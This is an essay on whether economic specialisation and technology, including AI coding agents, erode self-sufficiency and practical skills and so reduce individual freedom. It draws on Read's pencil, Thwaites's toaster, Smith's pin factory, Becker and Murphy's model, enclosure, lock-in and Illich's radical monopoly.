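# Technological dependence, lost practical skills and individual freedom

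## The claim that development makes people dependent and less free

People in rich countries live almost entirely on things that other people make. They buy their food, hire someone to mend the boiler, and heat their homes through networks of pipes or cables that few of them could describe. Economists have mostly counted this as progress, since a person who does one job well and trades for everything else ends up with far more than a person who does every job. But people have long worried that someone who can no longer feed or house themselves has to keep taking part in the economy that provides these things, whatever they think of its terms. In the last few years this worry has extended to artificial intelligence (AI), because people now hand over writing and reasoning as well as manual work like digging and weaving.

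### A pencil and a toaster

The best-known illustration of this dependence is *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958), in which a pencil recounts its family history and claims that no single person on earth knows how to make one. Leonard Read ran the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market institute. Much of his essay lists the people and materials needed to make a pencil. Loggers fell the cedar in northern California and Oregon. Miners dig the graphite in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), and the clay mixed with it comes from Mississippi. The eraser is made with rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy. Read also includes the people who made the saws, grew the loggers' coffee and poured the concrete for the dam that powers the sawmill. By his account, millions of people contribute, and none of them, including the president of the pencil company, supplies more than a tiny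 part of the know-how. Most of them have no interest in pencils and trade the little they know for things they want.

Nobody can make a factory pencil from scratch, tools included, though anyone can make a simple writing tool by pushing a piece of charcoal into a split stick.

Half a century later Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried something very similar with an electric toaster. He learned of Read's essay only afterwards. In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2011) describes buying the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and taking it apart. He counted 157 parts, or 404 once he had broken those down as far as possible, and at least 38 materials. He reckoned a chemist might have found more than a hundred. He cut the list to five (steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel) and set out to get each one from the ground and work it with pre-industrial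 tools.

In a talk, *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites describes taking a suitcase of iron ore back to London by train from a closed mine that had reopened as a tourist attraction. Modern metallurgy textbooks were useless to him because they are written for readers with a smelting plant, so he followed one of the earliest, a sixteenth-century treatise, using a leaf blower instead of bellows. After a day and half a night, he had a lump that was not iron. He finished the job in a microwave oven, following a patent he had found online. He noticed that the smaller the scale he worked on, the further back in time he had to look for a method.

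He had trouble with the other materials too. He extracted copper from acidic water from an old mine on the Isle of Anglesey and got mica from the Scottish hills. He asked the oil company BP for a jug of crude oil to make plastic, but BP never called back. He then made a plastic from potato starch, but snails ate it, and he ended up using scrap plastic from a recycling plant. He never made steel good enough for a spring, so the toaster could not pop up, and he could not insulate the wires. When he plugged the toaster in, it toasted for about five seconds before the heating element melted.

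All this took nine months, 1,900 miles of travel and £1,187.54, about three hundred times the price in the shop. The Victoria and Albert Museum, which bought the toaster and the apparatus for its collection, notes that the sum covers only what Thwaites spent directly, so the ratio would be higher if his labour were counted. He admits on the project's web page, *The Toaster Project* (2010), that he also cheated. He took trains, looked things up on Wikipedia and walked to the mines in shoes somebody else had made. By the end he had given up on the rule itself, telling Britt that "there is no from scratch, for anything" in *The Toaster Project*, an interview for the magazine *Dwell*.

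Thwaites's toaster project tested how hard it is to copy a modern product alone. Living independently at some simpler standard is a different task, and it is the one that matters for freedom. Thwaites concedes that toasting bread over a fire would have been a lot easier than building the toaster.

Neither Read nor Thwaites mourned lost independence. Read thought the pencil was good news for liberty, because millions of people cooperate to make it without a "master mind" giving orders. He took this as proof that a society can leave its members alone and still have pencils made and, he thought, mail delivered. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009) printed a statement in which Thwaites called his project a reaction to the idea that self-sufficiency is possible or desirable, though he was equally unhappy with the view that more stuff for less money is always better. The argument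 that dependence makes people less free starts from the same facts but leads to a conclusion that neither man drew.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Economic development makes people specialise and rely on each other.
2. This makes independent living harder.
3. People lose the skills they would need for it.
4. Losing that way out makes a person less free.

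So later generations will have less freedom than earlier ones, and AI speeds this up.

*Specialisation* means doing a narrower range of tasks and getting the rest by exchange. An article in The Conversation points out that people who spend years becoming emergency nurses or programmers do not spend those years learning to grow food or build a shelter. Specialisation leads to *interdependence*, in which people rely on each other for goods, services or knowledge they do not produce themselves, as nurses and farmers do for food and medical care. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to meet one's needs without outside supply, so a family with good land and the knowledge to farm it could have that ability and still shop at the supermarket.

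An *exit option* is a way of life a person could actually take up if they stopped relying on a given system. Most countries legally allow people to disconnect from the electricity grid and live in the woods, but that permission is of little use to someone with no land, no savings and no idea how to keep warm in winter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, makes the same distinction for organisations. A hospital or a bank might have every legal right to switch off an AI system, and someone in place to do it, but still be unable to because it has no other way of doing the work. On that account, the test is whether people can reverse the arrangement in practice, since they may have a nominal right to withdraw that they cannot use.

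*Deskilling* is the general word for a fall in human skill linked to technology or to how employers organise work. Worries about it go back to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century, according to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM. The word covers two processes that are easily confused. In *skill decay*, a person loses through disuse something they could once do. An *unformed skill* is one the person never acquires, because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Ess, who writes on digital ethics, similarly distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", the disappearance of the settings in which people would have learned. The distinction matters for claims about generations, because a programmer who has grown rusty knows what the skill was like and may regain it with practice, while someone born later may never have learned it and may have nobody nearby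 to teach them.

Dependence can also grow without deskilling. Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, gives the example of an AI system that does something no human could, such as sorting through an enormous body of data. No one has lost a skill, yet people now need the machine to do the job. This is a reason to separate the claim about reliance from the claim about lost skill, even though the two often appear together.

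The premises also differ in type. Whether people specialise, whether independent living gets harder and whether skills disappear are questions of fact. Whether losing an exit option makes someone less free depends partly on what "free" means, which philosophers disagree about. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that the losses accumulate from one generation to the next and that nothing people gain along the way makes up for them. According to the article in The Conversation, individuals depend on their technologies more than ever and can also do more than ever. The argument is consistent with people being able to do more, so its defenders have to show that the option of leaving counts for more than just one option among a large and growing number.

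Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California, gives one of the plainest versions of this claim about AI. Green argues that when one person delegates a job to another, someone still knows how to do it and can explain it, but when the job goes to an AI system, there may be no such person. Green then imagines the extreme case, in which people have lost all their old skills and depend on AI for everything they could never do themselves. They would still choose their goals but would rely entirely on machines to reach them. Green compares them to a master who cannot get anything done without the slave and is therefore a kind of captive too, an image taken from readers of the philosopher Hegel. Green is troubled by dependence on something else's intelligence, but not much by dependence on fire or electricity.

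*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses the word "enfeeblement" for the erosion of human ability through over-reliance. It describes a loop in which people who rely on AI for a task get worse at it, which gives them more reason to rely on AI. Each decision to use the system makes acting without it slightly harder, until a society may find that it has dismantled what it would need to go back. The survey describes how this could happen but does not establish how far it has gone in any actual society.

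### Relying on people, on systems and on tools

"Dependence" covers some very different relationships, and Thwaites's nine months contain most of them.

He relied on particular people. Jan Cilliers, a professor of mineral processing, explained to him over fish and chips how to make steel. A miner called Ray took him underground after he asked repeatedly. Such people can be persuaded, but they can also refuse. Kew Gardens would not let him cut into its rubber tree, so the wires had no insulation.

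Thwaites also relied on impersonal systems, such as the railway, Wikipedia and the electricity mains. No one at the power company decides each day whether to supply him, so he does not need to ask for favours, but he also has no Ray to nag when the supply fails. City dwellers depend on such systems for power, food and waste removal, and notice them mainly when they stop.

He also relied on tools he could keep at home, the leaf blower and the microwave. Someone who owns a tool doesn't depend on a provider who could withdraw a service or raise its price, but may not know how to repair the tool if it breaks.

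The distinction between tools that work on their own and tools that depend on outside systems is not sharp, since even a microwave needs mains electricity. Navigation at sea gives a clearer contrast. A sextant, a hand-held instrument for measuring the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, works for as long as the officer holding it knows how to use it. A GPS receiver may also belong to the ship, but it needs signals from satellites that somebody else runs. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching the sextant, partly in case an attacker interfered with GPS and partly to give navigators a better feel for what their computers were doing. A sextant takes more skill to use but depends less on outside systems, so a person who switches to GPS can easily notice the convenience and miss the change in what they rely on.

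### Whose self-sufficiency?

A claim that people "used to be self-sufficient" needs to specify which people and what size of group it means. A single person almost never is self-sufficient, if only because everyone starts life as an infant. A household can come much closer. Economic historians use the term "closed-household economy" for one in which a family consumes what it produces and trades nothing, and modern homesteaders try to recover part of that. Even in such a household, members divide the work, so the person who bakes may not know how to use an axe.

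A village can be self-sufficient even if none of its households is, because the households, including the smith's and the miller's, trade with one another. The same is true of a country, whose self-sufficiency is usually called *autarky*. Measured in calories, Australia produced 173 per cent of the food it needed in 2007, while Japan produced 40 per cent in 2009. Yet very few Australians could feed themselves from their own land, so a national surplus is almost no guide to what any one citizen could do alone.

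Even a whole country could not make Read's pencil on its own. The United States produced about one and a half billion pencils a year, but used graphite and pumice from different parts of the world. Thwaites also found an example of national dependence, though he wasn't looking for one. The mine on Anglesey had once been the largest copper mine in the world, but it was no longer producing copper when he went there to collect coloured water.

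Comparisons across time tend to shift between these levels. The independent peasant of the past usually belonged to an independent household or village, so the fair comparison today may be a group that leaves together, not a hermit. Writing about AI shifts in the other direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* moves from individuals who lose their abilities, through organisations that automate, to a whole society that cannot manage without the machines. A society might lose the ability to go back while some of its members keep it, or the reverse.

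### Programmers and AI agents in 2026

The question is now a practical one in programming. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now write much of the code that programmers used to write. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of the changes proposed in September 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, began as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75 per cent in April, up from 25 per cent in 2024. These figures don't measure what programmers could still write unaided, but the working day has clearly changed. Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, describes how Boris Cherny,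 who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, runs five copies of it at once and moves between them to give instructions and check their work.

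## Why economic development makes people specialise

When programmers hand a job to an agent and check the result, they are dividing work that one person used to do. People have divided work for as long as there have been trades, and economists broadly agree on why this makes people richer. Their standard example is a pin factory.

### The pin factory

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith guessed that a man with no training in pin-making could scarcely make one pin in a day and certainly not twenty. Smith counted about eighteen operations in making a pin, and in the workshops of his time nobody did them all. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and others sharpened the points, made the heads, fixed them on and put the finished pins into paper. In one small, badly equipped workshop, ten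 men shared the work and made around 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. That is at least 240 times what Smith thought an untrained man could make alone.

Smith's comparison somewhat overstates the gain from dividing labour. He compared trained men using machinery with untrained men working without it, so part of the gap comes from training and equipment. He gave no figure for a skilled pin-maker working alone, who would surely have made more than twenty pins a day.

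Smith gave three reasons why specialisation raises output. First, workers became more dexterous. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while a boy who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. Second, workers saved the time they would have lost moving between jobs, as a country weaver did when he left his loom to work in his field. Third, people who spent all day on one operation were more likely to think of a machine for it. Smith told of a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He tied the valve to another part of the engine with string so that it would open and shut by itself and he could go and play.

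Smith thought that differences in talent between adults were mostly a result of specialisation rather than its main cause. He believed a philosopher and a street porter had been much alike as small children, and that their occupations had made most of the difference. If he was right, the division of labour makes experts skilled at their own work and also leaves them unable to do much else.

### Ann and Ben

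People who could manage alone often choose not to, because trading can save them work. Suppose that Ann and Ben each need ten loaves of bread and a coat. Ann is faster at both jobs, but she can still gain by trading with Ben. She could bake ten loaves in the time she takes to make a coat, while Ben could bake only four in the time he takes to make one. If Ann bakes 18 loaves and gives Ben eight of them for a coat, and Ben makes both coats and two loaves, each ends up with ten loaves and a coat for less work than it would take alone.

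| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to bake a loaf | 1 | 3 |
| Hours to make a coat | 10 | 12 |
| Total hours working alone | 20 | 42 |
| Total hours when they trade | 18 | 30 |

Economists call this *comparative advantage*. It explains why trade can pay even for someone who is better at everything.

At this stage Ann can easily stop trading with Ben. If they quarrel, she goes back to working 20 hours, only two more than she works now. But suppose she makes no coats for some years and gets so slow that one would take her 20 hours. She notices nothing while the trade continues, because she still works 18 hours. If the trade ended, though, she would have to work 30 hours instead of 20.

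Her bargaining position is worse too. She would once have refused to pay more than ten loaves for a coat, since she could sew one in the time it took to bake them. Now she is better off paying anything up to twenty. If Ben asked for fifteen, she would do well to accept, and she would work 25 hours, five more than when she did everything herself. He could only get that price if Ann had no other tailor to go to. (Smith thought that a tradesman with hundreds of customers did not depend on any one of them.)

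Nobody forced Ann into this. Trading with Ben made sense at the start and it still makes sense after she has lost the skill.

### How far specialisation goes

Smith believed that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their work. A village does not have enough customers for a full-time porter, but a city does. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, disagreed that market size is usually the limit. They pointed out that a large city has many paediatricians with similar skills who compete for the same patients. If only market size limited specialisation, each could have moved into a narrower speciality. They raised the same problem with Smith's own example. Several factories in England made pins, which were cheap to ship, so if market size were the only limit, the factories could have combined and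 divided the work further.

They answer that coordinating specialists is difficult. People have more reason to shirk when they get a smaller share of what the group produces. Any one of them can withhold work to get better terms from the others, and they can misunderstand one another. For example, if each doctor treated only one disease, parents who did not know what was wrong with their child would have to visit several doctors.

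In Becker and Murphy's model, a "team" of n identical workers shares out the tasks equally, so each worker's job gets narrower as the team grows. The members need not work for the same firm, and by this definition the millions of people behind Read's pencil are a team. Net output per person is:

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

The first part is the gain from specialising. H is general knowledge, A is the level of technology, γ sets how much knowledge helps, and θ sets how much people gain from narrower jobs. The second part is the cost of coordination, where λ sets its level and β sets how fast it rises with the size of the team. If β is larger than θ, the costs eventually outgrow the gains, and there is a best team size:

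n* = (θ·A·H^γ / (β·λ))^(1/(β−θ))

The best team is larger when people know more and smaller when coordination costs more.

As a simple example, suppose A = 1, γ = θ = ½ and β = λ = 1. If H is 64, the best team has 16 members who each produce 16 units after costs, while a person working alone would produce 7. If H rises to 256, the best team has 64 members who each produce 64 units after costs, while a person working alone would produce 15. Doubling λ while H stays at 64 would cut the best team from 16 members to 4.

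In this example, a person working alone gets 15 units in the more knowledgeable economy, up from 7. But that is less than a quarter of what a team member gets, down from almost half. So in this model, economic development means that people give up more by choosing to live independently, although it doesn't make independent living harder in absolute terms. The model leaves out fading skills and rising land prices, either of which could make the person working alone worse off in absolute terms too.

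Becker and Murphy supported the model with examples. Probably no more than 15 per cent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, but over 75 per cent of American doctors were by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. European cities of the sixteenth century had perhaps a few hundred occupations, while the telephone directory of even a small American city listed thousands of specialised services. These examples illustrate the model more than they test it, and Becker and Murphy admitted that someone who thought market size explained specialisation could reinterpret them. They also noted that American doctors specialised much more than Canadian and Western European ones. Doctors in all these countries presumably had access to much the same medical knowledge, so something besides knowledge must also affect how much they specialise.

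The economist Benjamin Jones found a similar pattern among inventors. In a 2009 paper, he argued that each generation faces a heavier "burden of knowledge", because inventors have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. They can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower field and work with people who know the rest. Jones used a large set of patent records to show that inventors were getting older at their first invention, becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn.

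New knowledge can also make old knowledge unnecessary. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay that disputes Jones's idea, gives an example from astronomy. Once astronomers described the planets' orbits as ellipses, their successors could make progress without mastering Ptolemy's complicated system of circles. The example is good evidence that the burden doesn't have to keep growing, but the essay's argument is harder to reconcile with the patent records, in which teams did get larger.

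### Was anyone ever self-sufficient?

Economics explains why people specialise more as they get richer. It does not show that they started out independent, and historical evidence suggests they did not.

Even hunter-gatherers, whom we might expect to be self-sufficient, seem normally to have relied on others for food through a long childhood. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, compared records of who brought in food among the Ache and the Hiwi of South America and the Hadza of East Africa. Children in all three societies ate more than they produced until their mid to late teens. By the age of fifteen they had eaten more than a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives, but had produced less than 5 per cent of what they could expect to produce. Three societies are a small sample, however, and researchers elsewhere have recorded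 children who could gather more than they needed for the day.

Adults went on learning for years. Ache men's daily returns from hunting peaked at about age 35, and Hiwi women's rate of digging roots peaked between 35 and 45. Hill, one of the anthropologists, learned to chop down palm trees as fast as Ache women did, but even after some practice he could not extract the edible fibre as quickly as they could.

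A foraging band could feed itself without outside supplies, but even its skilled adults relied on each other for food. Among the Hadza, the men brought in the meat and the women dug the roots. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family*, a study of shared childcare, cites research by Hill and Hurtado on South American foragers, in which a husband and wife could not get enough food for themselves and their children without help. An Ache hunter could have a bad three months because of illness, injury or luck, so families had to share if their young children were to survive. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes this kind of sharing as social insurance, in which each household gives up a little now to avoid a severe shortage later.

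The American colonial farm is the other popular picture of independence. The historian Carole Shammas attacked it in a 1982 article, calculating that the average American spent over a quarter of their budget on imports. *Wheels, Looms, and the Gender Division of Labor in Eighteenth-Century New England* (Ulrich, 1998) quotes her finding that at one point the colonies imported enough worsted stockings from England each year to give every adult man a pair. Farming families did some spinning, knitting and weaving, but they could not make all the cloth they needed, and Ulrich adds that most of them never meant to.

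Ulrich's own evidence suggests that development does not always push people towards specialisation. She counted the spinning wheels and looms in court inventories of dead people's belongings. In Essex County, Massachusetts, almost half of households had a spinning wheel in 1700, but only 6 per cent had a loom. Families took their yarn to a weaver, usually a man who had served an apprenticeship. Over the next fifty years the share of households with looms tripled, and wives and daughters took up weaving at home. One such daughter, Ruth Henshaw, wrote in her diary that on her twentieth birthday in 1792 she had spun three skeins of linen and woven three yards of wool.

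So New England households became less specialised in cloth while the economy around them grew and they bought more goods from abroad. Home weaving let a family use odd hours and avoid running up debts at the shop. Weavers still borrowed tools from their neighbours and traded labour with them. Home weaving also lasted in parts of Canada well into the industrial age. Inwood and Wagg, in *The Survival of Handloom Weaving in Rural Canada Circa 1870*, found that it survived partly because weavers used industrial inputs, and that weavers sold some of their cloth as well as using it at home.

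*Daily Life in the Early American Republic* (2011), a popular account, puts the share of Americans who worked the land at about 90 per cent in 1790 and about 3 per cent in the early twenty-first century. The figures are rough, and a farmer who sold wheat to buy stockings was not self-sufficient. But most people in 1790 at least knew how to grow food and had somewhere to grow it.

Unpaid work inside the home has fallen less than one might expect. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated the weekly hours people spent on tasks such as cooking and cleaning. For women of prime working age, the total fell by about six hours between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005. For men of the same age, it rose by 13 hours over the century. Much of the work had moved from women to men, and some of the fall for women came from the decline of the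 full-time housewife. Ramey reports in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* that housewives themselves cut their hours only slightly between 1900 and 1965.

Hours of housework are a poor measure of self-sufficiency, because an hour with a washing machine counts the same as an hour at a washboard, but only the washboard can be used without electricity. The things households make for themselves have changed more than the time they spend on housework. According to the Historical Statistics of the United States, specialised firms now sell many of the goods and services that mothers once provided at home. Food eaten away from home made up about 15 per cent of Americans' food spending in 1929, and its share later rose to between two and three times that.

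This evidence supports the first premise only in a modified form. Individual self-sufficiency never existed as a normal way of life, and complete household self-sufficiency was rare at best, at least in colonial America. But some foraging bands could feed themselves, and some farming households could supply a large part of their own food and cloth. Most people in rich countries have lost these kinds of self-sufficiency. They rely on strangers for nearly everything, while their ancestors relied on relatives and neighbours for a good deal and on distant merchants for some things.

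### One person doing many people's work

AI could reverse the trend towards specialisation. A shopkeeper who would once have hired a programmer, a designer and a bookkeeper might do all three jobs with an AI system.

There are some signs of this in software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines whether organisations were starting to build programs they used to buy. A company that only needs to crop pictures and remove their backgrounds, for instance, might have a coding agent write a small tool and stop paying for a full image editor. The paper cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey does not show how much money this involved or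 how well the home-made tools worked. Over the longer period the paper covers, purchased software took a growing share of American investment, so customers as a whole have not stopped buying it.

Economic theory does not settle whether AI will make people more or less specialised. If AI makes it easier to coordinate people, Becker and Murphy's model predicts larger teams and narrower jobs. By contrast, *The Demand for Coordination*, a theoretical paper on how organisations assign tasks, concludes that easier communication often leads to less specialisation, because broad jobs and frequent communication between colleagues work well together.

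AI may also reduce the advantage that a human specialist has over a generalist with a good assistant, which would mean a smaller θ in Becker and Murphy's formula. In the numerical case above with H at 64, cutting θ from ½ to ¼ shrinks the best team from 16 people to between two and three. But if AI also made everyone four times as productive, by raising A from 1 to 4, the best team would again have 16 people. Whether AI shrinks teams depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that for the whole economy.

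Even if AI produces more generalists, they will not be as self-sufficient as a foraging band was. According to Malo and colleagues, a customer who builds software still has to pay for checking, hosting and maintaining it, and for dealing with its failures. The program may also include open-source code, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which AI weakens the supply of this code, because its maintainers get less feedback and less reward when AI agents use it on other people's behalf.

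Checking is especially hard for someone who takes on unfamiliar work. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist supervising a coding agent who spotted an invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. The physicist could do this because the program was about physics. A shopkeeper who has taken over from a bookkeeper may be unable to tell that the accounts are wrong.

Some of this reliance can be temporary. A program written by an AI agent doesn't have to use AI when it runs, so a firm can keep using it after cancelling its subscription. But the firm will need the agent again, or a programmer, if the program breaks and nobody on the staff understands the code.

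Ann can do more jobs herself without becoming more independent. Suppose a company offers her a machine that lets her make a coat in two hours. She can then stop trading with Ben and do both the baking and the tailoring herself, producing her ten loaves and a coat in 12 hours. If the company withdrew the machine, she would have to spend 20 hours making the coat by hand, for a total of 30 hours of work, or go back to Ben, who might have closed his workshop by then.

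## Why living independently gets harder when others stop doing it

Ann could go back to Ben only if he still had a workshop, and that depended on his other customers. If they had all bought the machine too, he would have closed, even if Ann had never used one. Other people's choices make independent living harder in several ways. Some only make dependence more tempting, while others take away things an independent household needs.

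### What a day's weaving was worth

Ruth Henshaw wove her three yards of wool in 1792. A generation later the power loom reached Massachusetts. Nathan Appleton, who helped found the cotton mill at Waltham, recorded that its plain sheeting sold for 30 cents a yard in 1816 and 8½ cents in 1829. Someone who wove three yards of similar cloth in a day saved her family 90 cents in 1816 and about 26 cents in 1829, before subtracting the cost of the yarn.

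As in Becker and Murphy's model, the *opportunity cost* of weaving at home (what a person gave up by doing it) had risen, even though the work itself had not become harder. A day's pay from most other work now bought far more cloth than a person could weave at home in a day.

Cheap cloth alone is a poor reason to call a family that wove its own less free, since they could still weave and could now also buy cloth cheaply. The case is stronger when they have to buy something whose price depends on what other people earn, such as land. A family that wants ten acres to feed itself has to outbid commercial farmers and commuters who want a paddock, but the vegetables it eats bring in no money to bid with.

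### A cow on the common

Many English villagers once had rights to graze a cow or gather fuel on common land they did not own. Enclosure replaced those rights with private, usually fenced, property. Between the early seventeenth century and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts covering about 6.8 million acres, roughly a fifth of England.

Historians have argued for over a century about what enclosure did to the poor. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, in *The Village Labourer* (1911), held that it destroyed their independence. J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that population grew in enclosed villages too, because the new farms needed plenty of labour. In 1990 Jane Humphries shifted attention to women and children, who did much of the grazing and gathering. She calculated that a cow could be worth a large fraction of a labourer's wages, so a family that lost its grazing came to rely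 much more on the man's job. Leigh Shaw-Taylor answered in 2001 that most labourers in the villages he studied had no right to graze a cow by the time Parliament enclosed the land. More recently, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that enclosure raised crop yields and made landholding more unequal.

Chambers's evidence is about employment, not independence. A villager who lost a cow and gained steady work may have eaten just as well, but now depended on an employer. Shaw-Taylor's objection is more serious because it implies that fewer people had that independence to lose. Enclosure ended this way of living for some families, though probably for fewer than the Hammonds believed.

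### Bills that a household can't pay in potatoes

A household with enough land and skill to feed itself may still need money. Britain began to collect a hut tax in what is now Kenya in 1901. Once officials wanted the tax paid in cash, a family that grew all its own food had to sell some of it or send somebody out to earn wages. Officials said openly that they hoped the tax would push Africans into working for European settlers. Property taxes in rich countries have a different purpose, but a homesteader also needs cash to pay them and can eventually lose the house by not paying. Hunting or fishing for food usually requires a paid licence.

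Other rules require houses to be connected to mains services. Robin Speronis lived in Cape Coral, Florida, on rainwater and solar power. In 2014 a magistrate ruled that she had to connect her house to the city's water system, while conceding that the code was not always reasonable. There are good reasons for such codes, since one household's bad drains can make its neighbours ill. But they are generally written for houses with mains services, so anyone who wants to live without them has to win an exception.

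### Arthur's model of lock-in

Other people's choices can have the same effect without any law. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in a 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, people choose one at a time, in random order, between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it.

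Suppose that someone who prefers B values it at b = 10 and values A at a = 6, and that every existing user adds r = 0.1 to a technology's value. This person will choose A anyway once its lead in users is large enough:

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/r = 40

If A gets more than 40 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so A gains every new user from then on. Arthur showed that one of the two technologies is certain to pull ahead like this eventually, and that the winner depends on the order in which people happen to arrive. He called the result *lock-in*. The losing technology may be the one that would have served everyone better in the long run.

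Economists disagree about how often an inferior technology survives because people already use it. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in 1985 as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. Someone who wants to leave a system can ignore this dispute. The *switching cost* matters to them, which is what they must give up to leave for another system or for none, and it can be high even if people adopted the best technology.

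An app becomes harder to live without as more shops and friends rely on it. In China, people use WeChat for both messages and payments. The American policy writer Brink Lindsey, in an essay for his series *The Permanent Problem*, describes what happened after protesters hung banners from a Beijing bridge during the Covid pandemic. Within hours, many people who had shared photographs of the banners had their WeChat accounts suspended. They lost their usual way of talking to friends, buying food and getting train tickets, and some called it "digital death".

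### Cars and walking

In Arthur's model, everyone wants either A or B. The social critic Ivan Illich was more interested in people who want neither. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he used the term *radical monopoly* for a kind of product that makes it impractical to meet a need without it. If one company sold all the soft drinks in a country, people could still drink water. Illich thought cars were different because, whatever their make, they had reshaped cities like Los Angeles until people could hardly get around on foot or by bicycle.

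Illich put numbers on this in *Energy and Equity* (1973). In a passage reprinted in *Ivan Illich on Cars*, he added the hours a typical American man spent driving and parking to the hours he worked to pay for the car, its fuel, insurance and fines. The total was 1,600 hours a year to travel 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour. Illich claimed that people in countries without a transport industry managed about the same speed on foot and spent only 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time on travel, while the American spent more than a quarter of his waking hours on it.

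The comparison understates the time a car saves. Most people walk at about three miles an hour, so 7,500 miles on foot would take 2,500 hours, 900 more than by car. Illich's better point is that people without cars seldom need to go 7,500 miles. Their shops and workplaces are nearby, since a shop that nobody could reach on foot would have no customers. Once most customers drive, a supermarket can move to the edge of town and the corner shop may close. Anyone who still walks then has further to go, with no benefit in return.

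### A bus with fewer passengers

An option can disappear even though nobody wants to get rid of it. Suppose a village bus costs £100,000 a year to run, however many people use it, and its 1,000 passengers share the cost equally, so each pays £100. Then 600 of them buy cars. Of the 400 who still want the bus, 200 would pay up to £200 a year, 150 up to £400, and 50 up to £1,000.

| Passengers | Each pays | What happens next |
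|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £100 | 600 buy cars and leave |
| 400 | £250 | 200 find it too expensive and leave |
| 200 | £500 | 150 more leave |
| 50 | £2,000 | Nobody will pay this, so the bus stops |

Each passenger left voluntarily, and the 600 drivers may have had nothing against the bus. Yet the 50 people who valued it most have lost it, and they can't get it back even if they are willing to pay ten times the original fare.

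The bus was also worth keeping, because the 400 people who wanted it would together have paid up to £150,000 for a service that cost £100,000. If the operator had charged the three groups £150, £300 and £500, it would have covered its costs exactly and all 400 would have stayed. But the operator would have to know who belonged to which group, and passengers have good reason to understate how much they value the bus. A council could avoid that problem by paying the operator £60,000 a year, which would bring the fare for the 400 back to £100.

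Services do not always collapse like this. If each of the 400 had been willing to pay £300, the bus would have kept running at £250. Collapse is most likely when a service has high fixed costs and most of its users have only a mild preference for it. The same arithmetic applies to a blacksmith, a village school or any other service that an independent household can't easily replace.

### Do optional technologies become compulsory?

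The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a much broader claim in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant every method worked out rationally for efficiency, in government and personal life as well as in industry. *Technology in the Digital Age*, a blog post that summarises his argument, lists the idea that technique is autonomous, growing without human control or moral judgement. Ellul thought people hardly choose between methods, because once one is clearly more efficient, a firm or an army that rejects it loses to rivals that don't. The blog post applies a milder version of this to smartphones, which people can refuse only if they accept drastic inconvenience.

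In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined what a technology needs around it to work. A car is useless without roads, fuel and mechanics, so a society that adopts cars has to reorganize itself to supply them, and people then find it natural to plan their lives around the result. Winner did not think this put technology beyond human control. He suggested that people deliberately disconnect from some systems for a while to find out how much they depended on them. A 1995 manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs, popularized the claim that optional technologies become compulsory.

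But many of the pressures in this section came from decisions that somebody could have made differently. Parliament enclosed the commons by statute, and colonial officials set the hut tax. Even the distances that make people drive are partly political. The Daily Parker's *Auto oriented development is a radical monopoly* (2023) suggests that Americans may do much of their driving because land-use laws spread destinations apart. The Dutch also own plenty of cars, yet they make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, largely because their towns have spent decades building safe routes. Cars don't have to displace cycling, but a country has to keep paying for both if it wants people to have the choice.

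Ellul could answer that governments are under the same pressure as everybody else and will usually choose efficiency. Several European governments have recently had to decide what to do about cash, and their decisions are a way to check this claim.

### Keeping cash alive

Cash gives people a modest kind of independence, because they can pay without a bank account or telephone, and during a power cut. But cash, like a village bus, costs money to run however few people use it, because somebody still has to maintain the cash machines and drive the vans that carry the notes.

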